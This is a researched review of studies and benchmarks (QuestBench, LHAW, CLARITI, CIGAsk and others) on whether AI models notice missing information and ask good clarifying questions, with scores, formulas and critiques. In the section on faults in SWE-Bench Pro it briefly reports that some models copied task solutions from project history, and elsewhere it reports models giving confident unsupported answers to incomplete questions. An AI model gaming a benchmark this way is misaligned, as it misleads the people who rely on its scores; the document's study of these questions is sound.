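The target is y. The problem already gives x₁, so asking for it is pointless, but a model that learns x₀ can calculate y. A set of variables is sufficient if their values, together with the constraints and the values already given, determine the target. The smallest sufficient set here is x₀ alone. Every QuestBench problem that lacks a fact can be solved by learning the value of one variable.

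The model can choose between asking for x₀, asking for x₁ and "No questions needed". Li and colleagues measure how hard such a choice is by the average number of random guesses, without repeats, needed to hit a right option:

expected guesses = (number of variables + 1) ÷ (number of sufficient variables + 1)

For the eggs, this is (3 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2. The one right option is equally likely to come up first, second or third, so its average position is also 2.

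The logic problems are about an imaginary person called Alice. A problem might have three rules: if she is rested, she is calm; if she is calm and kind, she is pleasant; and if she is pleasant, she is rested. The model is told that Alice is kind and has to find out whether she is pleasant. It can ask whether she is rested. If she is, she is also calm and therefore pleasant, and if she isn't, she can't be pleasant. It can also ask whether she is calm. If she is, she is pleasant because she is also kind, and if she isn't, she can't be rested and therefore can't be pleasant. A problem can therefore have several right questions.

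The planning problems involve stacks of blocks, and the target is the shortest series of moves that reaches a goal. Suppose the goal is to put block b on block a, but the model doesn't know whether block d is on top of b. If it is, d has to come off first, so the model should ask about d. In some problems, the unknown facts don't change the shortest plan, so the right choice is "No questions needed".

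For arithmetic, annotators translated school problems into equations and discarded any they found ambiguous. The researchers then withheld one value needed for the solution. Models were given the problems either as equations or in words.

### The first results

The experiments ended in March 2025, so the scores below only cover models available by then. The prompts included no examples and no instruction to reason step by step. The last three rows give scores for a conventional search program that works back from the target through a fixed number of steps.

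| Model or program | Logic | Planning | Equations | Worded arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Search, 3 steps | 39.0% | 5.8% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| Search, 5 steps | 80.6% | 27.2% | 100% | 100% |
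| Search, 10 steps | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

The arithmetic problems were probably easy because they have few variables and need little searching. The logic problems offer 38 options on average and the planning problems 46. Based on the paper's averages, a random pick would be right at least about one time in seven on logic but only about one time in thirty on planning, because fewer of the planning questions are sufficient. Claude's 30.1% on logic is less impressive given how often a random pick would be right.

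Claude's 7.5% on planning is partly due to the prompt. When Li and colleagues told it to reason step by step, its score rose to 34.0%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's planning score from 24.5% to 16.4%, and other tests of prompting have also found changes that helped one model and harmed another. Adding four worked examples lowered Gemini's planning score from 47.3% to 19.3%.

### Search depth

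Search depth is the number of steps a solver must work back from the target to find the missing fact. In Alice's case, one step leads from "pleasant" to "calm" and a second leads to "rested". The average depth is about 2 for arithmetic, 4 for logic and 7 for planning.

All the leading models did worse on logic problems as depth increased, but the rank correlations were weak, between −0.15 and −0.28 (−1 would mean that every deeper problem was harder). Depth made almost no difference on planning problems (−0.11 to 0.10). The expected number of guesses predicted planning scores better, with correlations as strong as −0.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

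Li and colleagues suggest that models may do something like a backward search on logic problems but guess, or check the options one at a time, on planning problems. Correlations can't establish this. The expected number of guesses depends on how many options there are and how many are right. The number of variables had little effect on planning scores, so the number of right questions seems to be what matters. Models that guess would do better when more questions are right, but so might models that reason imperfectly.

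### Solving a problem and knowing what to ask

A model might choose the wrong question because it can't do the underlying reasoning. To test this, the researchers put the missing fact back and had each model solve the complete problem. They then counted a model's choice of question only on problems where it had solved at least one complete version.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed this check for 4,273 of the 7,500 planning problems. It chose a right question in 53.8% of those, compared with 47.3% of all 7,500. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the check for 5,176 and chose a right question in 43.4% of those. Both models therefore often failed to identify the fact they needed, even when they could have used it. However, the check required only a valid plan, while choosing a question requires comparing the shortest plans from several possible starting positions.

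On logic, the check hardly changed the scores. Claude passed it for 1,120 of the 1,150 problems, and its score rose only from 30.1% to 30.8%. The paper presents this as a sign that good reasoning may not be enough to find the right question. But passing the check is weak evidence that a model could solve the logic problems, because each answer is only true or false and a problem can have several complete versions, so a model that guesses would often get at least one right. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed the check for 1,101 problems, though it chose a right question in only 0.09% of cases.

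Across models and problems, solving and asking were only moderately related. The rank correlation was 0.40 for planning and between 0.22 and 0.30 for the other three sets.

### Answering "not sure"

Li and colleagues also mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to solve each one or answer "not sure" if a fact was missing. In the planning set, 41.8% of the problems were incomplete. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "not sure" to 4.6% of all problems in the set, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 1.4% and GPT-4o to 0.7%.

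Models did better on the other problems. One measure, with a maximum of 100, combines the share of incomplete problems that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Claude scored 57 on logic and 11 on planning, while flagging problems at random would score 42 on both. Li and colleagues think planning may be so difficult that models don't recognise their own uncertainty and guess. They also cite earlier findings that training on human feedback encourages overconfidence.

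Noticing that a fact is missing is also a different ability from identifying it. The correlation between the two was only 0.09 on logic and 0.11 on planning, but 0.26 to 0.29 on arithmetic.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found a related problem in more recent models, which answered complete questions well but often gave unsupported answers to incomplete ones. Reinforcement learning made a model better at both detecting missing information and declining to answer, but the model still sometimes detected the gap and gave a definite answer anyway.

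### Results from 2026

No one appears to have published scores on the original QuestBench for models from late 2025 or 2026. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes an unrelated benchmark with the same name, built by students at Peking University. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, including Zi Wang, who also worked on the original QuestBench. They extended its logic and equation problems to leave out up to four facts, and tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several versions of Qwen3.

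Models did almost perfectly on the equation problems even with several values missing, so Huang and colleagues wrote harder ones. The logic problems remained difficult. When models could name up to four facts to ask for, none chose exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little.

These percentages can't be compared directly with o1-preview's 49.9%, because a model now has to name every fact in one particular set, while QuestBench accepts any single sufficient question. If a model had an independent 60% chance of finding each of two facts, it would find both only 36% of the time. So newer models may well have improved on problems with one missing fact, but they haven't mastered the whole logic task. There seem to be no newer scores for planning.

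The new experiments give better evidence that models find it harder to ask for missing facts than to solve the problem. Huang and colleagues report that models answer the logic problems correctly once they receive all the missing facts, so their failures come from asking for the wrong facts or too few. The models called incomplete problems complete only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

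### Asking in the model's own words

A list of questions makes the task easier in one way, because the model only has to recognise a good question, not think of one. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) has no such list. Each of its 2,310 mathematical problems lacks one fact, such as the resistance of one component in a circuit, and the tested model has to request it in its own words. GPT-4o mini is given the missing fact and supplies it only if the request matches. Otherwise, the tested model can try again until it runs out of allowed requests. The table shows the results for prompts without examples.

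| Model | Never obtained the fact | Obtained it, wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 18.7% | 7.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 68.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 23.1% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3% | 54.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 57.4% | 3.3% |

On these problems, the models differed mainly in mathematical ability. GPT-4o mini obtained the missing fact about as often as GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 gave nearly three times as many correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained the fact most often but failed to use it correctly in more than a third of all problems.

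This is the reverse of the logic results, probably because the gap is often easy to see. When a circuit has an unlabelled resistor, it is almost obvious what to ask for, whereas in a logic problem dozens of facts about Alice are unknown and only a few matter. Some failures to obtain the fact may also be due to errors by GPT-4o mini, which Al Bateh and Saab acknowledge can misjudge whether a request matches. Those errors could help explain why models of such different ability failed at similar rates.

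### What a QuestBench score leaves out

QuestBench gives a question full credit or none, while EIG also gives partial credit. Suppose we add the rule that if Alice is generous, she is calm. Asking whether she is generous would then settle the target only if the answer is yes. If there is an even chance that Alice is pleasant, and half of all pleasant people are generous, this question has an EIG of 0.31 bits about the target, while asking whether she is rested has an EIG of 1 bit. QuestBench would give no credit for asking whether she is generous, the same as for asking whether she is kind, which the model already knows.

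Both measures give sufficient questions the top score, because these questions leave no uncertainty about the target and so have the highest possible EIG. The measures can differ only in how they score insufficient questions, and a test that ignores those differences can't distinguish a model that chooses a nearly sufficient question from one that guesses.

The test also stops after one choice, though in a conversation a model could recover from a bad start. In the logic problems with two or three missing facts, Huang and colleagues compared interactions where the model's first question asked for a needed fact with interactions where only its second question did. For 12 of 14 models, the share of interactions that ended with enough information differed between the two groups by no more than 5 percentage points. This shows that a bad first question does little harm if the model corrects itself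 immediately, but the comparison doesn't measure how often models do so.

QuestBench prompts the model to choose a question, and in the prompt for their step-by-step logic test, Huang and colleagues tell the model that the facts are insufficient and that it must ask before it answers. A good score on either test therefore doesn't show that a model would ask without being prompted to.

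## Agents given incomplete instructions

An agent repairing a program or preparing a payroll has to notice for itself that a detail is missing, and it can often find that detail in the files without asking. Researchers can score the agent by whether asking improved the finished work, which is closer to the value of information than any count of bits. But this score also depends on the task and on how well the agent uses the answer.

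### Removing a detail that matters

In February 2026, Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) from tasks in three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, in which agents work with a range of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair real programs or add features to them. They kept the tasks that current agents could at least partly complete with full instructions.

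A language model first splits each instruction into separate pieces of information, such as a file name or a deadline. It rates each piece from 0 to 1 for criticality (whether the task fails without it) and guessability (whether the agent could work it out):

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A required name for the output file, which nobody could guess, scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The model then deletes one or two of the pieces and tidies the sentence.

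These ratings are only estimates. In one task, the agent must calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates, then save a sheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The shortened instruction leaves out the calculation but keeps the column names, so a sensible agent could probably guess what to do. Pu and colleagues therefore ran three trials of each shortened task without letting the agent ask questions. They called the missing detail outcome-critical if all three trials failed, divergent if some succeeded and the results varied, and benign if all three succeeded.

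Deleting information from a task sometimes leaves a different but complete task. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", and an agent can do that perfectly but still fail the original test. When every trial of a shortened task ended in the same wrong result, another model checked whether this had happened, and the researchers dropped the tasks where it had. The final set has 285 shortened tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

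On TheAgentCompany, making details vague did more harm than deleting them. Replacing details with phrases such as "the file" produced 173 outcome-critical tasks, while deleting the same details produced 146. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages an agent to make a confident assumption, whereas the agent may notice if the detail is missing.

### What agents gained by asking

In the main experiment, the agents also had a tool for asking a simulated user questions. GPT-4.1 played the user and could see both versions of the instruction, but was supposed to reveal only information from the original. The agents' system prompt warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to use the tool to get any missing details. Agents without such a warning might ask fewer questions.

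Each agent tried every task three times, and a task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Gain per question is the increase in the percentage of tasks solved, divided by the number of questions asked across all attempts. GPT-5.2 asked roughly 287 questions on SWE-Bench Pro, and the share of tasks it solved rose by 22 percentage points, a gain of about 0.08 points per question. The table shows ten of the 14 combinations of benchmark and model.

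| Benchmark and model | Full instructions | Shortened, no asking | Shortened, asking allowed | Attempts with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 32% | 37% | 18% | 0.24 |
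| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% | 0.08 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% | 0.04 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% | 0.08 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% | 0.06 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% | 0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% | 0 |

Asking helped most on MCP-Atlas, where every model gained at least 21 points. The gains on TheAgentCompany were between 4 and 7 points, or about four to six more tasks out of 85. Differences that small may not come from the questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average share of intermediate checks passed rose by 7 points when the tool was available. That increase must come from chance or the added wording in the system prompt.

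GPT-5.2's gain of 22 points on SWE-Bench Pro is much larger, but the way the researchers sorted the tasks may have inflated it. Without asking, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical tasks and all of the others. No other model's results match the categories so exactly, which suggests that the researchers sorted the tasks by GPT-5.2's own trials. If so, the outcome-critical tasks are the ones it happened to fail three times, and it would probably have solved some of them in a second round without asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same tasks without the missing detail.

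### Why gain per question doesn't rank questions

Gemini 3 Pro's gain of 0.24 points per question on TheAgentCompany is the highest in the study, but it comes from about four additional tasks, and the published figures are inconsistent. A total gain of 4.8 points at 0.24 per question implies about 20 questions, but asking in 18% of 255 attempts implies about 46. With 46 questions, the gain per question would be about 0.10, which would still rank first on that benchmark if the other models' figures were recalculated the same way.

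Even a correct figure would be a poor measure of the questions' wording or content, because a selective model asks mainly where it needs help most. Suppose two models ask identical questions on the ten tasks with the most serious gaps, and each solves eight more of them as a result. One model stops there and gains 0.8 tasks per question. The other asks 40 more questions about lesser gaps and solves four more tasks. Its gain falls to 0.24 tasks per question, even though it solved more tasks and its first ten questions were just as good.

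An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas shows the same effect. When the system prompt described the user as a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions, and its pass rate on intermediate checks was 16.7 points higher than without the tool. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, the same model asked 266 questions on the same tasks and gained 25.6 points. The average gain per question fell from 0.13 to about 0.1 points, and the additional 142 questions added about 0.06 points each. Whether they were worth asking depends on how much interruptions burden the user, which Pu and colleagues did not measure.

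Agents can also recover some missing details without asking. An agent that isn't told which function to change can often find it by reading the code. A model that searches the files well will solve more of the shortened tasks unaided, so it has less to gain from asking questions than a weaker model does. This is especially noticeable on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all the benign tasks and 88% of the divergent ones without help. It still had plenty to gain on the outcome-critical tasks, where it solved only 48% with the tool available, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2. Its failure to ask probably lowered its score on those tasks.

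Gain per question can't be compared between benchmarks of different sizes. If a benchmark had twice as many similar tasks, a model would ask twice as many questions for the same percentage gain, so its gain per question would halve. The count also seems to treat several questions sent together as one. Bundling questions in this way was the most common fault in phrasing that a language model judge found across models. The judge found faults in phrasing in 97% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked something.

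According to the judge's other labels, models asked about the wrong things in 35% to 47% of the attempts that included questions, but failed to use a correct answer in only 7% to 15%. In Battleship, by contrast, Llama-4-Scout's main weakness was using the answers. An instruction such as "save it as april-payroll.xlsx" is much easier to apply than a clue about a hidden ship.

### Faults in the full instructions

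LHAW assumes that the original instruction contains everything the agent needs, which is doubtful for SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a review by software engineers found 249. The faults included instructions that omit requirements the hidden tests enforce, tests that reject correct solutions, and tests that accept incomplete ones. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

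The simulated user knows only the original instruction, so an agent could ask the right question about a requirement that appears only in the tests and still learn nothing. Pu and colleagues avoided many tasks with such requirements by using only those that three reference models had each solved at least once in three attempts. However, that filter doesn't remove tasks with lax tests, and it may favour tasks whose solutions the models already know. A model has no need to ask questions if it can copy the solution from a project's history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models did this.

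### Which missing information affects success

LHAW shows that a missing detail can cause failure, but not which kinds of detail an agent should ask about first. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig studied this in *Asking What Matters* (April 2026), using 500 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, an older set of programming tasks. They divided the information in the reports into six categories, including error messages and software versions. GPT-5 then rewrote each report three times, leaving out different categories.

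The same open-weight agent, Seed OSS 36B, attempted 700 of the rewritten tasks without asking questions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports. The researchers divided this drop among the categories using Shapley values, a game theory method for sharing credit among people who work together.

It is difficult to value one piece of information because its value depends on what else the agent knows. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks with neither the error message nor the software version, 36% with the error message alone, 24% with the version alone and 44% with both. The error message adds 16 percentage points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after the version, so its Shapley value is the average, 18 points. The version adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6 points. The two values add up to 24 points, the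 full improvement from 20% to 44%.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict success from which of the six categories of information were present. They then calculated each category's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to a prediction across all 720 orders in which the categories could be added. Error information had the highest average Shapley value, 0.183, followed by details of how to implement the fix, at 0.098. Expected behaviour averaged 0.057 and references to outside documents 0.036.

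The ranking is tentative because the categories' margins of error overlap. The averages also show only how strongly each category affected the predicted chance of success, not whether it raised or lowered that chance. Still, error messages plausibly help most, since they often include the file and line where a program failed.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people omit most often is not the information that matters most. They write that expected behaviour was missing from 65% of a sample of poorly specified reports and error information from 33%, but their table reverses the two percentages. If the table is right, the most important category, error information, is also the one most often missing, and their argument fails.

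### Questions that a user can answer

Even an important question doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call a question answerable if the full report contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. They had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about all 500 shortened reports, then compared the answerable questions with the unanswerable ones.

Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as an error message, and for exact values instead of general descriptions. They were also small requests that the user could carry out. A user can answer "Which Python version?", but "What is the optimal version?" requires them to solve part of the problem. Asking for a ten-line script that reproduces the fault is better than asking for a description of the whole system.

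The definition is narrower than ordinary usage. A real user can run a command and send the agent the output in a minute, but the simulated user can provide the output only if it is already in the report. A real user may have forgotten something she wrote down, though.

The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a question-writing model with 8 billion parameters. They rewarded it for questions that were specific to the report and not already answered in it, that the user could answer, and that concerned categories with high Shapley values. CLARITI asks all its questions before work begins. A simulated user answers them, and the same Seed OSS agent then attempts the task, so differences in the results come from the questions, not the agent's programming ability. The table shows the results on 250 reports.

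| Source of questions | Questions per report | Answerability score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 0.339 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 0.369 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 0.373 | 36.8% |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 0.341 | 24.4% |
| CLARITI trained without the category reward | 2.2 | 0.390 | 32.0% |
| Full report, no questions | – | – | 41.6% |

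CLARITI solved three more tasks than GPT-5, too few to show that it is better, but it asked about 40% fewer questions. It recovered 75% of the success lost through the missing information, and GPT-5 recovered 69%. (The paper's 88% compares CLARITI's success rate with the rate for full reports, without subtracting what the agent could do unaided.) About 26% of CLARITI's questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For a report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 requested an intermediate file and asked whether the spaces in it were explicit, which few users would know.

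Dividing the improvement by the number of questions makes more sense here than in LHAW, because every questioner worked on the same reports and supplied information to the same agent. CLARITI gained 4.8 points for each question it asked per report, and GPT-5 gained 2.6. Part of the difference may reflect diminishing returns. The researchers found that success levelled off as the number of questions grew, so GPT-5's first three questions might have achieved nearly as much as all five.

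The answerability scores are surprisingly low. If they are plain shares, only about one of CLARITI's three questions had an answer in the full report. The scores also don't predict success very well. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the results of the version trained without the answerability reward that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work. But GPT-5 nano had almost the same answerability score and solved 29.6% of the tasks, compared with that version's 24.4%. It asked twice as many questions, so it probably got a larger number of useful answers.

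### Deciding when to ask

CLARITI normally asks before the agent has tried anything. In one case it asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones and GPT-5 nano only redundant ones. But the researchers regard CLARITI's restraint as a by-product of the rewards. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested a way for agents to decide at each step whether to ask.

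A common method is to have an agent rate its confidence in its next action. But confidence can be low either because the task is difficult or because the request is incomplete, and the agent should ask the user only if the request is incomplete. Matsnev's prompt therefore has the agent score its confidence in the action separately from its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score runs from 0 if the request has only one correct reading to 1 if critical details are missing, and the agent has to ask if the score is 0.5 or more.

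He tested this in a simulated online shop and a text-based household, with about 100 tasks in each. Half the requests lacked details, such as a product's colour or the object to move. An agent that asked about an incomplete request received the full version. The table compares agents that gave one score with agents that gave two. F1 combines the share of the agents' clarifying questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests they asked about, using the same formula as the Battleship targeting score.

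| Model | Shop, one score | Shop, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The second score improved F1 in nine of the ten comparisons, often by a lot. But an agent that asked about every request would be right to ask half the time and would catch every incomplete request, which gives an F1 of 0.67. On the shop tasks, only GLM-4.7 scored higher. GPT-OSS-120B made the right choice on only 21% of the shop tasks, far below the 50% expected by chance. Its errors are so consistent that its standard for completeness may differ from the one used to label the tasks.

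Agents that made better decisions about whether to ask didn't succeed more often overall, even though they received the complete request when they asked a justified question. Averaged over the five models, the success rate in the shop was 10.0% with one score and 10.3% with two. In the household, it fell from 41.2% with one score to 37.3% with two, mainly because DeepSeek's rate dropped from 54.0% to 22.9%. Matsnev found that agents in failed attempts often spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete and little on what action to take.

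The threshold of 0.5 also suits some models better than others. Raising it to 0.75 increased DeepSeek's F1 in the household setting from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07, because GPT-5.1 then rarely asked. A developer would have to set the threshold separately for each model. The request score also measures only how much the user left unsaid, not how much an answer would improve the result, so an agent following the rule would interrupt the user to ask about a missing detail that LHAW would classify as benign.

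### How often deployed agents ask

The only developer data on this question appear to come from Anthropic, which published a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026. Because Anthropic makes Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions instead of isolated actions. According to a figure caption reproduced by MarketNews, the comparison of questions and interruptions covers 500,000 interactive sessions.

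According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, more than twice as often as on simple ones. Users interrupted it in 7.1% of turns on those complex goals. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the most common reasons Claude stopped in the study. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21% and to clarify a vague request in 13%.

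Many of these questions differ from those in LHAW, where the user has one correct detail to supply. For example, a choice between two workable designs may have no correct answer until the user states a preference. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes gaps an agent can fill through its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle, and says Anthropic's models need to tell the two apart.

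The rates don't show whether Claude asked at the right times. Missing technical context was the most common reason users interrupted, at 32%, and in some of those cases Claude may have failed to ask when it should have. The study also doesn't show how often an answer changed the result, because ordinary sessions aren't rerun with the agent continuing without asking. The rates can't be compared with LHAW's, because they are based on turns in a conversation, while LHAW's are based on whole attempts at a task.

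## Prompting and training models to ask better questions

In Battleship, Twenty Questions and QuestBench, the rules or the prompt required the model to ask questions. Ordinary requests don't, so a model that can choose good questions may still never ask one. Developers who want it to ask can tell it to in the system prompt or train it to recognise when a question is worthwhile.

### What models do by default

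Chatbots in 2024 seldom asked clarifying questions. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) sampled 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model classified more than 23% of them as missing important information, such as a request for parking near 72nd Street that didn't name the city. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, hedged or asked a clarifying question more often when more information was missing, but it still answered most of the severely incomplete requests directly.

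Herlihy and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is the cause. The people who rate answers usually see one reply at a time, so an attempted answer may look more helpful than a question that would have led to a better answer one turn later. Raters also have to guess what the user wanted, and they may prefer long answers that cover every possibility because they don't have to use the answers themselves. The paper does not test this conjecture by training a model differently.

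Newer models from different developers differ in how often they comply with a questionable request or ask for clarification. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models 100 requests that conflicted mildly with the values developers usually train into them, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama-3.3-70B. They fell into three tiers by how often they complied. Nearly every reply either complied fully or asked for clarification, so the tiers mostly reflect how often the models asked. Gemini complied with all 100 requests, while Qwen complied with 96 and asked for clarification on two.

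Some of these questions may not have been attempts to obtain missing information. The study counts them as noncompliance, and a model trained to avoid unkind messages may ask about such a message instead of refusing to write it. The other five models labeled each reply by vote, with only moderate agreement on these requests (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). The six models also come from different generations, so the results don't cleanly separate the developers' approaches.

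How often a model asks clarifying questions also depends on the task. In Pu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked when it was programming but usually did when it worked with a range of software tools.

### Telling a model to clarify

Herlihy and colleagues tried two instructions on GPT-4, using a simulated user who wanted film recommendations. Telling the model to consider whether it had enough information and then respond accordingly hardly changed its behaviour. The second instruction was to ask about important factors the user hadn't specified, and otherwise to answer directly. With this prompt, GPT-4 often asked more than three questions when the request contained almost no detail, asked fewer as the request became more complete, and usually answered directly when nothing was missing.

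They scored each recommended film by the share of the user's preferences it met, so a film that met three out of four scored 0.75. The second instruction improved the scores most when the request revealed one preference or none. A system that chose a response strategy by looking up the five most similar past requests did slightly better. But the simulated user answered every question truthfully and never gave up, whereas a real user might leave if given a long list of questions.

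*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The raw prompts were short requests such as "Plan a vacation in Europe". The clarifying prompts added an instruction to ask exactly three questions before starting. The checklist prompts specified rules, context and the format of the answer. Each kind had 24 trials across summarising, explaining, planning and coding tasks.

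| Prompt | Average score out of 8 | Average turns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Clarifying | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |

The checklist's lead doesn't show that checklists work better than questions, because the checklist prompts already contained the missing details. The European holiday prompt specified seven days for two adults, a $2,500 budget, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving. "Generate code for user input" became a request for a Python program that recognises palindromes. Users who know such details in advance should include them, but clarifying questions are meant for users who leave them out.

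The study is also too small to rank the models. Claude scored slightly higher with clarifying prompts (7.38) than with checklists (7.25), while Grok scored about the same when told to ask questions (5.50) as with raw prompts (5.38). One person handled each model, so these differences could come from the person as much as the model. The scorers knew which kind of prompt had produced each answer.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested whether a model told to clarify can avoid asking questions about complete requests in realistic data, which neither earlier study did. It used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous, for example because a table covers two years and the question doesn't specify which one. GPT-4o played the user and was given the intended meaning. The table shows the results for different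 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The answer score measures how closely the answer's wording matches the correct answer, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
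| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When the model could choose whether to ask for clarification, it did so more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. It scored lower when made to ask every time than when it answered directly. Training on about 1,300 example conversations improved its answers, but the trained model never asked for clarification.

Prompted models also asked vague questions. In one case, the user wanted the operating loss carryforward (past losses that a company can set against future tax) from a table covering 2018 and 2019. The prompted model asked for more context, and the user repeated the request. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and then gave the correct figure. However, the researchers had told the simulated user to reveal nothing in reply to vague questions, and a real user might have mentioned the year.

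An instruction wasn't enough for this small model. It might be enough for the strongest models of 2026, which follow instructions much better, but Li, Wu and Meng didn't test any of those.

### CIGAsk's two rewards for asking

CIGAsk uses reinforcement learning to teach a model both when to ask and what to ask. The CIG in its name stands for counterfactual information gain, which is what the first reward measures. A separate copy of the model, called the reference model, estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed:

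gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the question's realised information gain is log₂(0.8/0.2) = log₂(4) = 2 bits. Both versions of the conversation include the model's question, so the model gets credit for what the user added and not for any hint in the question's wording.

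CIGAsk measures the same gain with natural logarithms, in units called nats, and gets 1.39. It multiplies this by 0.3 to give a reward of about 0.42. Before multiplying, it caps gains at 2 nats and losses at 0.5, so a reply that lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 brings a penalty of only 0.15. Training compares each reward with those for other questions about the same problem, so a useful question must also be better than the alternatives.

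This first reward can't train a model to start asking, because it is calculated only when the model has asked something. The second reward therefore uses a label in the data to score whether a question was warranted.

| The user's question | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

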